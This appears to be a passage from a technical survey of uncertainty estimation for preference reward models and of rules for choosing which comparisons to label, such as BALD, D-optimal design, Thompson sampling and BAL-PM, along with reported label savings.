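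The reward models in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments score states of simulated robots and have two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives them more than 4,000 weights. To make the belief manageable, Zhou and Biyik first train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps and save 200 weight vectors along the way. They then extract 200 directions from the saved vectors and write the weights as $\theta=\theta_*+Ba$, where $\theta_*$ is the final weight vector, the columns of $B$ are the directions and $a$ holds 200 coordinates. The filter keeps a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ only for $a$.

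For one comparison, let $c$ be 1 if the labeller chooses A and 0 otherwise, $\hat p$ the predicted probability of A, and $g$ the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to $a$. Treating the label as a single number, the update is

$$s=g^\top\Sigma g+v,\qquad k=\frac{\Sigma g}{s},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k\,(c-\hat p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-s\,kk^\top$$

The constant $v$ is the assumed variance of the label noise. Before each update, the filter also adds a very small amount to the covariance, which stops it from relying too heavily on old data. Zhou and Biyik draw 100 samples of $a$ from the Gaussian and convert each one back to a full set of weights.

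The noise setting matters a lot. Under Bradley-Terry, a label has variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 when the two options are equally good, but Zhou and Biyik fix $v$ at 0.07. The table shows the effect of one choice of A under a standard normal prior for the reward gap.

| Calculation | Mean of the gap | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian update | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| One filter update with $v=0.25$ | 0.40 | 0.80 |
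| One filter update with $v=0.07$ | 0.94 | 0.53 |

A variance of 0.07 is correct for pairs where labellers make the expected choice about 92% of the time. That suits the simulated labellers in these experiments, who made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs, but it makes the filter overconfident after comparisons between nearly equal options. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, and that combining a small $v$ with a wide prior led to overfitting.

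PreferenceEKF was tested on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 60 comparisons in each after the first eight. With active learning, it took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time an ensemble of five needed. A full Laplace approximation took nearly six hours, and sampling the last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo took about 13 hours. Much of the difference arises because the other methods retrained on all the data after each label.

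PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices better than ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo. It still did best when every method used only five samples. But robot policies trained on the different methods' rewards all performed similarly.

The weights cannot move outside the 200 chosen directions, so the filter represents no uncertainty about anything those directions cannot change. A single Gaussian also cannot represent two separate groups of plausible rewards. None of the methods predicted choices well on the crowdsourced human labels that Zhou and Biyik used. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the people had different preferences. If so, the likelihood would be as much at fault as the approximation. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

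### Reward models that output a distribution

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a network whose prompt contains $N$ example comparisons and a new pair of responses. The network outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that a labeller with the preferences shown in the examples would choose one response over the other. The method does not put a distribution over the network's weights.

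For each response, the network returns a utility $h$ and an evidence score $e$. For responses A and B, these determine the mean $m$ and the concentration $\kappa$ of the distribution:

$$m=\sigma(h_A-h_B),\qquad \kappa=\log(1+e^{e_A})+\log(1+e^{e_B})+1$$

The distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(m\kappa,(1-m)\kappa)$. Its mean $m$ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and its variance is $m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa$ is the concentration. With a mean of 0.75, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, while a concentration of 82 gives 0.05. Each sample is a choice probability for one pair, so it doesn't provide a reward function that covers other pairs. The method trains a single network, but each judgement requires a longer prompt.

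When the labeller chose A, the training loss is

$$\psi(\kappa)-\psi(m\kappa)+\frac{\omega}{N}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(m\kappa,(1-m)\kappa)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. The difference of digamma functions is the average of $-\log q$ when $q$ is a draw from the output distribution, so it rewards giving A a high probability. The KL term penalises departures from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all probabilities as equally likely. Hong and colleagues use $\omega=0.1$ in their main tests, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows.

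Exact Bayesian inference would give the KL term a weight of 1. A weight of $\omega/N$ has the same effect as counting each label $N/\omega$ times. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore always output

$$\kappa=2+\frac{N}{\omega}$$

With $\omega=0.1$, one example gives a concentration of 12 and eight give 82, whether or not the eight agree with one another. In the ideal case, each example adds ten to the concentration, so the developer's choice of $\omega$ determines how confident the model is.

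Hong and colleagues prove that the best concentration is finite and show that the trained model's concentration rises with the number of examples, but they do not plot concentration against the model's errors. The evidence that the mean responds to the examples is much stronger. On a dataset about safe answers, accuracy rose from 69% with one example to 89% with 32. When every label was reversed, so that harmful answers were marked as preferred, accuracy rose from 55% to 88%. An ordinary reward model, which cannot use examples, scored 87% on the normal labels and 13% on the reversed ones.

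### Whether ensembles know where they are wrong

Gleave and Irving ran an early direct test on language reward models in 2022. Their ensembles had up to 1.3 billion parameters per member and scored summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated.

Gleave and Irving also tested epistemic uncertainty separately, which required knowing the true probability of each choice. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, used it as an artificial labeller, and trained ensembles on its labels. For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the artificial labeller's probabilities, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions. The rank correlation between error and uncertainty rose from about 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42.

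Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from the human data for labelling. None of their three selection rules did significantly better than choosing at random. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can disagree. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one.

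Even a perfect posterior might not give a correlation much higher than 0.36, because an ensemble's average can be close to the truth by chance even where the posterior is wide. Suppose the members and the true reward gap are independent draws from the same Gaussian posterior, and the logarithm of the posterior's width varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a fairly uncertain pair has about 1.6 times the typical width. The correlation would then be roughly 0.25 with three members and 0.4 with 42, close to what Gleave and Irving measured.

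Their result is therefore consistent with either a poor ensemble or a good ensemble applied to summaries that are all about equally uncertain. In the second case, as they acknowledge, no selection rule could do much better than chance. The calculation also casts doubt on their suggestion that thousands of members might be enough, because adding members beyond 42 would barely change the correlation.

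Rank correlation also can't detect the suspected fault, that the ensemble members are too alike. This should make their spread too small everywhere, but dividing every spread by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. A better test would check whether the errors are as large as the spread predicts.

### Comparing methods on newer models

*RewardUQ* compared head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation on a linear head. It started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods need more compute to run, so it tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. It trained each model on one of three preference datasets and evaluated it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

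The linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the head ensemble on one dataset. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better with Skywork models than with plain Qwen3 models. On plain Qwen3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, whose training also adjusts the features. This pattern would be expected if the quality of the features limits the quality of a posterior over the head.

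The way *RewardUQ* ranks models also favours accuracy. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, or confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

| Reward model | Accuracy | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Score |
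|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful uncertainty | 80% | 50% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Intervals of zero width | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Intervals of zero width | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |

On *RewardUQ*'s score, a model that reports no uncertainty does almost as well as an equally accurate model that is five times as likely to be confident when it is right as when it is wrong. Improving accuracy by ten percentage points raises the score far more than that difference in uncertainty does. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by discarding poorly calibrated settings before ranking the rest, and it acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs. Even so, its finding that size and starting model matter most partly reflects differences in accuracy.

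In *RewardUQ*, calibration errors were mostly below 0.10 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.04 for the bounds. But the measure for bounds penalises them only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so an interval from 0 to 1 would always get a perfect score. The bounds became much less reliable for head ensembles on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and *RewardUQ* suggests that overfitting may be responsible. It deliberately did not train policies on these rewards, so it did not test whether better scores lead to better policies.

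Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration on one simulated walking task, with three runs per method. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels, was second best, behind an ensemble that chose its own comparisons. When they pooled all 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF and Markov chain Monte Carlo were the best calibrated.

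These tests all involve one label at a time, so they cannot separate uncertainty about the reward from noise in the labels. Zhou and Biyik propose joint predictions of several labels as future work.

### A posterior relative to what?

A linear head with a Laplace approximation gives a reasonable posterior if its features contain everything that matters to labellers, its Gaussian prior is acceptable, and labellers follow Bradley-Terry. Changing the features changes the width of the posterior, even with the same labels. PreferenceEKF similarly depends on its 200 directions and its noise setting, and the Beta model depends on $\omega$.

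A distribution that depends on such choices can still help a developer decide which pair to label next, because that requires only a ranking of pairs by uncertainty. A method whose intervals are all three times too narrow may rank them well. Subtracting uncertainty from the reward during policy training is more demanding, because the size of the penalty depends on the interval widths. The experiments provide some support for using these methods to rank pairs, at least on simulated robots and with good features, but much less for relying on the widths, especially on responses unlike the training data.

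## How comparisons are selected for labelling

An acquisition rule is a formula for ranking unlabelled comparisons and choosing which ones to send to a labeller. These rules differ mainly in how they define a useful label, and some do not need a posterior.

### The selection loop

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a typical active learning loop for language models. Each round starts with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 candidates, and the acquisition rule chooses from a random 20,000. Rules that depend on predictions use the reward model from the previous round. The top 125 to 1,000 pairs go to the labeller, and Shen and colleagues then retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

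The labeller in these experiments is another reward model, which can label any pair. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) instead use human labels from an existing dataset. They hide each label until the selection rule picks that pair, so the rule can choose only from pairs that people have already labelled.

### Uncertainty sampling and information gain

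Suppose $K$ reward functions from an approximate posterior give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that a labeller will choose response A over response B, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose label is hardest to predict, which is the pair with the highest entropy $h(\bar p)$, where

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $\bar p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) also describes the variation ratio, $1-\max(\bar p,1-\bar p)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as entropy when there are only two options.

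Entropy treats noise in the labels and uncertainty about the reward alike. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate them by asking how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model. If $c$ is the labeller's choice and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, the expected reduction is

$$\mathcal{H}[r\mid D]-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathcal{H}[r\mid D,c]\big]$$

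Calculating this directly would require a new posterior for every candidate pair and every possible answer, as well as the entropy of a distribution over reward functions, which is hard to estimate. But the expression is the mutual information between the reward function and the label, and mutual information is symmetric. What the label reveals about the reward function therefore equals what the reward function reveals about the label:

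$$\mathcal{H}[c\mid D]-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathcal{H}[c\mid r]\big]\;\approx\;h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h(p_k)$$

The right side can be computed using only predictions from the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because this quantity is large when individual reward functions assign high probability to different answers. The table shows the rule applied to four pairs, using a four-member ensemble.

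| Pair | Members' probabilities of A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.160 |
| Z | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| W | 0.99, 0.99, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks X and Y equally, since the average prediction is 0.5 for both. For X, every member predicts an even split, so no answer could favour one member over another. For Y, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The first formula gives the same result. The members start with equal weights of 0.25, which have an entropy of 2 bits. If the labeller chooses A on pair Y, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and their entropy falls by 0.53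 bits to 1.47.

An older method, query by committee, has the members vote on each pair and picks the pair with the most even split. It ranks Y and Z equally because the members split two against two on both, even though a label on Y gives about 18 times as much information as a label on Z.

Houlsby and colleagues extended the rule to preferences by treating the reward as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values are jointly Gaussian. The difference between two rewards is then also Gaussian, so predicting a preference becomes ordinary classification of pairs. In their tests, entropy sampling did poorly on an artificial classification dataset with a block of noisy points. If labels have no noise, every $h(p_k)$ is zero and the two rules are identical.

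The difference between information gain and total uncertainty matters when human labels are noisy. Melo and colleagues' acquisition rule performed much worse when they replaced information gain with total uncertainty.

The variance of the choice probability, in the last column of the table, is also zero for X. Christiano and colleagues' original rule used a score of this kind, with an ensemble of three. When the members differ only slightly, the information gain in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is approximately the variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The same variance therefore gives a larger information gain when the average probability $\bar p$ is near 0 or 1. W has a lower variance than Z but more than twice the information gain, because an unexpected choice of B on W would be 17 times as likely under the last two members as under the first two.

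### D-optimal design

Information gain usually requires several sets of predictions. Shen and colleagues use a rule from classical experimental design that needs only one trained network. From the last-layer feature differences $d_i$ and the predicted choice probabilities $\hat p_i$, D-optimal design picks the set $C$ of candidate pairs with the largest value of

$$\det\Big(\sum_{i\in C}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

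The matrix inside the determinant is the Fisher information, which is the Hessian from the Laplace approximation without its prior term. A second version also includes the pairs that already have labels. If the posterior over the last layer is Gaussian, increasing the determinant by some factor lowers the posterior's entropy by half the logarithm of that factor, so this version approximates BALD.

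In the earlier example with two features, if each weight has a prior variance of 1 and there are 100 labels on pairs that differ only in the first feature, the determinant is 19.75 with the prior included. Another such pair, with a predicted probability of 0.75, would raise the determinant by 1%, a gain of 0.007 bits. A pair that differs by 1 only in the second feature, with the same predicted probability, would raise it by 19%, a gain of 0.12 bits.

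The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ makes the rule favour distinct responses with moderate reward gaps. Comparing nearly identical responses gives little information about the weights, and a very large gap makes the answer predictable. With a single feature, the information from one pair is proportional to $g^2\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, where $g$ is the reward gap. This expression is 0.06 for a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.09 for a gap of 6. At the peak, labellers choose the better response 92% of the time. With several features, two responses can differ greatly and still have a moderate gap, for example if one is more accurate and the other is kinder.

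Leaving out $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ gives a simpler rule that spreads labels across the feature space but may select comparisons with obvious answers. Like the Laplace approximation, both versions account only for differences that the features capture, so they score a pair near zero if its responses differ mainly in other ways.

### Thompson sampling

The rules so far give equal weight to information about good and bad responses. Thompson sampling instead concentrates on responses that might be the best. It draws a reward function from the posterior and selects the response that scores highest under that function, so the probability of selecting a response equals the posterior probability that it is the best. A second draw is used to select the other response in the pair. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* selects pairs this way.

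Suppose the posterior gives response A a 60% chance of being best, B 30% and C 10%. Two independent draws then produce A against B 36% of the time, A against C 12% and B against C 6%. In the remaining 46% of cases, both draws give the same response, and the developer has to draw again to get a comparison. As the posterior narrows, the draws give the same response more often and exploration stops by itself.

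*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to whole policies. It draws two policies from the posterior and runs both, and a labeller then chooses the better trajectory.

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate how informative a labeller's answer would be, so it may repeatedly pair two excellent responses even if labellers are known to be evenly split between them, as for pair X.

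### Volume removal and easy questions

Roboticists developed their own rules for learning a reward from a few dozen questions to one person. A popular one, volume removal, treats each answer as cutting away part of the space of possible rewards. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, define the removed volume as the expected drop in total probability when the likelihood of an answer multiplies the prior and nobody rescales the result. For two options it equals

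$$1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2=2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Volume removal depends only on the average prediction, so it ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does. On pair X, any answer halves the weight of every ensemble member. This counts as removing half the volume, although the members' relative weights haven't changed.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a person to compare two identical options is an optimal question under volume removal. They add that the method works in practice only because the search for a question usually stops at a local optimum instead of this useless global one. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, volume removal selects a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1.

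They propose information gain instead, and interpret its two terms as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty when giving it. The best questions are those the person can answer easily but the robot cannot predict, as with pair Y. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested both rules on simulated and real users and found that users gave more wrong answers under volume removal, most clearly in the early questions.

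Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule. If each question has a cost in the same units as information, the robot should stop asking when no question's expected gain exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.05 bits per question, Y and W in the table would be worth asking about, but X and Z would not.

All these rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. Planning the whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of possible questions, a greedy rule that asks roughly 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence gathers at least 90% as much information.

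### Redundant batches

A robot can update its reward model after every answer, but developers of language models usually send out hundreds of pairs at once, because many labellers work in parallel and retraining takes time. Picking the pairs with the highest individual scores then tends to fill the batch with near-copies, since similar pairs are informative for the same reasons.

If a batch contained pair Y twice, BALD would score the two copies at 1.06 bits in total, twice the gain from one label. The two labels together provide only 0.74 bits, because the first answer partly predicts the second. BatchBALD, a later rule, corrects this by scoring the whole batch jointly, but a batch of 320 pairs has about $10^{96}$ possible sets of answers. Melo and colleagues consider even approximate versions of BatchBALD impractical at this scale.

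The gradient approximation that Shen and colleagues use for D-optimal design gives low scores to pairs from crowded parts of the pool, but it gives two identical pairs the same score.

BAL-PM, the rule that Melo and colleagues propose, adds a term for the variety of the prompts. For a prompt $x$ with responses A and B, it maximises

$$U(x,A,B)+\beta\Big[\log R(x)-\frac{1}{m}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

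where $U$ is BALD's information gain. $R(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th-nearest prompt in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of prompts within half that distance that already have labels or are already in the batch, and $\psi$ is the digamma function. The terms in brackets are the parts of an entropy estimate that depend on $x$.

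After each selection, only $n(x)$ needs updating. The first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by $\beta/m$, the second by $\beta/(2m)$ and the third by $\beta/(3m)$. In theory $m$ is the number of feature dimensions, but Melo and colleagues found that small values often work better, and used 1. If $m$ were set to 4,096 for features with that many dimensions, the penalty for redundancy would be close to zero.

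The dataset of Reddit summaries has about 14,000 distinct prompts for roughly 93,000 pairs, so a batch can easily repeat prompts. In batches of 320, only about 70% of the prompts that BALD picked were distinct, while nearly all of BAL-PM's were, until it began to run out of new prompts. Removing either term from BAL-PM's objective made the learned model worse.

The entropy term does not depend on the responses, so it penalises a second pair on the same prompt even if the two pairs test different qualities. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are spread widely across the language model's feature space.

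### Learning enough to choose a policy

Information about the reward is useful only if it could change what the policy does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four steps. It can ask how much the person likes each of four foods. Every plausible best route includes the cherry and none reaches the pear, so only the apple and the corn affect the choice of route. The robot needs to ask only about those two, whereas a rule that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

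Their method first draws reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set $\Pi_c$ of policies that might be optimal. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, which is uncertain because the reward is. The method selects the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and then the question $q$ whose answer $c$ says most about that difference:

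$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathcal{H}\big[G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid D\big],\qquad q^*=\arg\max_{q}\, I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,c_q\mid D\big)$$

$I$ is mutual information. The cherry contributes equally to both routes, so it cancels in the difference, and a question about it scores zero. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions for their information about which policy is best, but this would require a distribution over all policies. It would also use questions to separate policies that are almost equally good.

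Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, likewise judge a method by its final policy. They measure simple regret, the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the final one, so poor behaviour while collecting labels does not count against the method. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts from existing comparisons by an imperfect labeller. This labeller is described by two numbers, one for how reliably the choices follow the labeller's own idea of the reward and one for how close that idea is to the true reward.

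PSPL uses these comparisons to form one posterior over the reward and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round it samples two pairs, each with a reward and an environment model, computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies and requests a preference label for the two trajectories. The final policy is the best one under the posterior mode.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove an upper bound on the simple regret. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and it is lower if the existing comparisons identify a nearly optimal policy. But it grows with the number of states in the environment, so it would be far too large to be informative in text generation, where every partial response is a separate state.

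Selecting comparisons for policy quality leaves the reward uncertain for behaviour that no plausible policy would produce. This reduces the number of labels needed, as long as the posterior is well calibrated about which policies are plausible. If it confidently underrates a good kind of response, no candidate policy will produce that response, and no comparison will correct the error. A reward learned for one policy may also be inaccurate for another, for example when a developer reuses it with a different language model.

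### How many labels are necessary in theory

Most guarantees for active preference learning are worst-case bounds, so they are no stronger for an easy dataset than for a hard one. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove what they believe is the first instance-dependent bound in this setting, which depends on the actual reward gaps. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

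Suppose the true reward gap of pair $i$ is $d_i^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector and $p_i$ is the resulting choice probability. Let $w_i$ be the share of all labels that goes to pair $i$. The difficulty of the collection is

$$\rho^*=\min_{w}\,\max_{i}\;\frac{d_i^\top F(w)^{-1}d_i}{(d_i^\top\theta^*)^2},\qquad F(w)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,d_jd_j^\top$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap, multiplied by the total number of labels. The denominator is the square of the true gap. A pair is hard if the estimate of its gap is imprecise relative to the gap's size, and the best allocation of labels minimises this ratio for the hardest pair. For a single pair that differs by 1 in its only feature, $\rho^*$ is about 5 if the gap is 1 and about 400 if it is 0.1.

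The leading term in the number of labels is $\rho^*$ times constants and logarithms, which is close to the best possible. Zhao and Jun show that if no true gap exceeds 3, any method with the same guarantee needs at least about $0.36\,\rho^*\log(1/2.4\delta)$ labels on average.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The reward must be exactly linear in known features, no pair may be an exact tie, and the developer must know in advance a lower bound on $p_i(1-p_i)$. Labellers must also give independent answers when they judge the same pair again. After the adaptive rounds, the algorithm has every selected pair labelled again, because its confidence intervals are valid only for labels that did not influence which pairs it selected.

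The terms in the bound other than $\rho^*$ can be enormous. By Zhao and Jun's formula, a linear head with 4,096 features would need more than 20 billion labels for the initial warm-up alone. The theorem therefore shows which pairs are worth labelling but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many labels are needed.

They also offer a practical rule without the warm-up. It picks the pair with the largest value of half the confidence interval's width minus the size of the estimated reward gap. Suppose the interval for one gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and another from −0.2 to 0.6. A rule based only on uncertainty would pick the wider interval, even though the sign of that gap is already settled. The practical rule picks the narrower one because its value is 0.2, compared with −0.5 for the wider one.

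In a simple case with $m$ unrelated pairs, where every gap is 1 except one of size $\epsilon$, a rule based only on width needs on the order of $m/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the new rule needs on the order of $m+1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 1,000 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the width rule needs 100,000 labels and the new rule needs 1,100.

This advice seems to contradict Bıyık and colleagues, who avoid near-ties because each answer provides so little information. The disagreement is about the goal. If every pair must end up in the right order, near-ties need many labels because each one is so uninformative. But misordering a near-tie also loses the least reward, so a developer who cares about the final policy would usually do better to leave such pairs unresolved.

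### Which rules need a posterior

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Smallest or largest reward margin | One trained network |
| Uncertainty sampling; volume removal with two options | An average prediction, from one network or several |
| D-optimal design | One network's features and predictions |
| Width minus margin | Confidence intervals, but no prior |
| Information gain; variance of the choice probability | A distribution over the choice probability for each pair |
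| Thompson sampling; Information Directed Reward Learning; PSPL | Samples of complete reward functions |

With a single network, uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest margin between its two scores. Some developers instead pick the pair with the largest margin. Shen and colleagues explain that this explores extreme rewards, which may help find very good responses, but the labels are often predictable. Neither rule distinguishes uncertainty caused by limited training data from noise in the labels, because a single network gives only one prediction per pair. The average prediction is then the same as the individual prediction, so the information gain is zero for every pair.

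D-optimal design falls in between, because it requires no sampling but its determinant describes the width of a Gaussian posterior around the trained head. The Beta distribution in Hong and colleagues' model is enough to calculate how much information a pair's label is expected to give about that pair's choice probability, but not enough for Thompson sampling.

Selection rules based on disagreement can also miss errors that all the posterior samples share. If every member of an ensemble fails to penalise a missing security check, the members will agree on the pairs that would expose the mistake, and information gain will rank those pairs low. Choosing part of each batch at random is a simple safeguard, because random selection can include these pairs even when the members agree.

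## How many labels active selection saves

A selection rule saves labels if a model trained on the comparisons it picks does as well as a model trained on more comparisons picked at random. Estimates of the saving range from nothing to more than tenfold, partly because some teams changed only the selection rule while others changed the whole training procedure.

### Early and small tests

Christiano and colleagues tested active selection in 2017 with mixed results. They generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, kept those on which their three reward models disagreed most, and compared this with training on random pairs. A program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement made performance worse.

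The timing of the labels also mattered. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so early comparisons may not cover what it does later.

Longer clips of behaviour can also make each comparison more helpful, as Christiano and colleagues found. In a simulated control task in *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave a modest gain over random choice, but clip length mattered more.

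Few tests use labels from real people. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 comparisons of behaviour in a simulated maze, and each selection rule could use only 15 labels. On individual users' data, random choice did slightly better than ensemble disagreement. On the pooled data, the trained policies scored 122.5 with random choice, 122.6 with disagreement and 103.6 with the ensemble's information gain. The paper's explanation is that active selection works better with larger pools, where finding the informative pairs matters more.

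### A tenfold saving and its parts

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. A reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on human feedback, supplied the labels. It scored two responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked one response at random using that probability. They compared four procedures.

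| Procedure | Source of responses | Pair sent for labelling | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Two random samples | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random samples | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Random two of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | The two of 16 with the highest variance in choice probability across 100 ensemble members | After every 64 labels |

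The information-directed procedure used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the simulated labeller would choose the trained model's response over the original model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

This tenfold figure compares the first row with the last, so it reflects the combined effect of fresh responses, frequent updates and active selection. Even without active selection, periodic and online training both did much better than offline training. Earlier versions of online training deteriorated after some number of batches, and adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this.

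Comparing online with information-directed training isolates the effect of selection fairly well. The main other difference is that the information-directed reward model has extra hidden layers, which did not help the other procedures. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains, but they give the factor by which labels are reduced only for the two combined. The factor for selection alone must be smaller. They say earlier work on active exploration for language models reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

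One of their examples suggests how selection helps. The prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." If 14 of the 16 responses said "positive" and two said "neutral", only 28 of the 120 possible pairs would contain different answers. With random selection, 77% of labels would then be wasted on differences in wording.

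Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a saving of a thousand times. This is an extrapolation. They fit each procedure's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. A saving of ten times at 20,000 labels and a thousand times at a million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The prediction also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

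### When random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection, with the same number of labels, in 27 combinations of model, task and judge. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. In nearly all of the other ten, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. The experiments used online DPO on models with up to seven billion parameters. Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current model's responses but does not fit a separate reward model.

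The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs for those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward. Neither step uses a posterior over rewards. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems are possible, however much the developer knows about labellers' taste. A large gap computed from a single network may be a correct prediction. The result is therefore evidence against this rule, but it doesn't test selection by ensemble disagreement or information gain.

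Active selection increased the time for each cycle of labelling and training from 9 to 181 seconds, a factor of 20.2. The extra time is a serious drawback when another model supplies cheap labels, but it would matter much less if a specialist needed ten minutes for each comparison.

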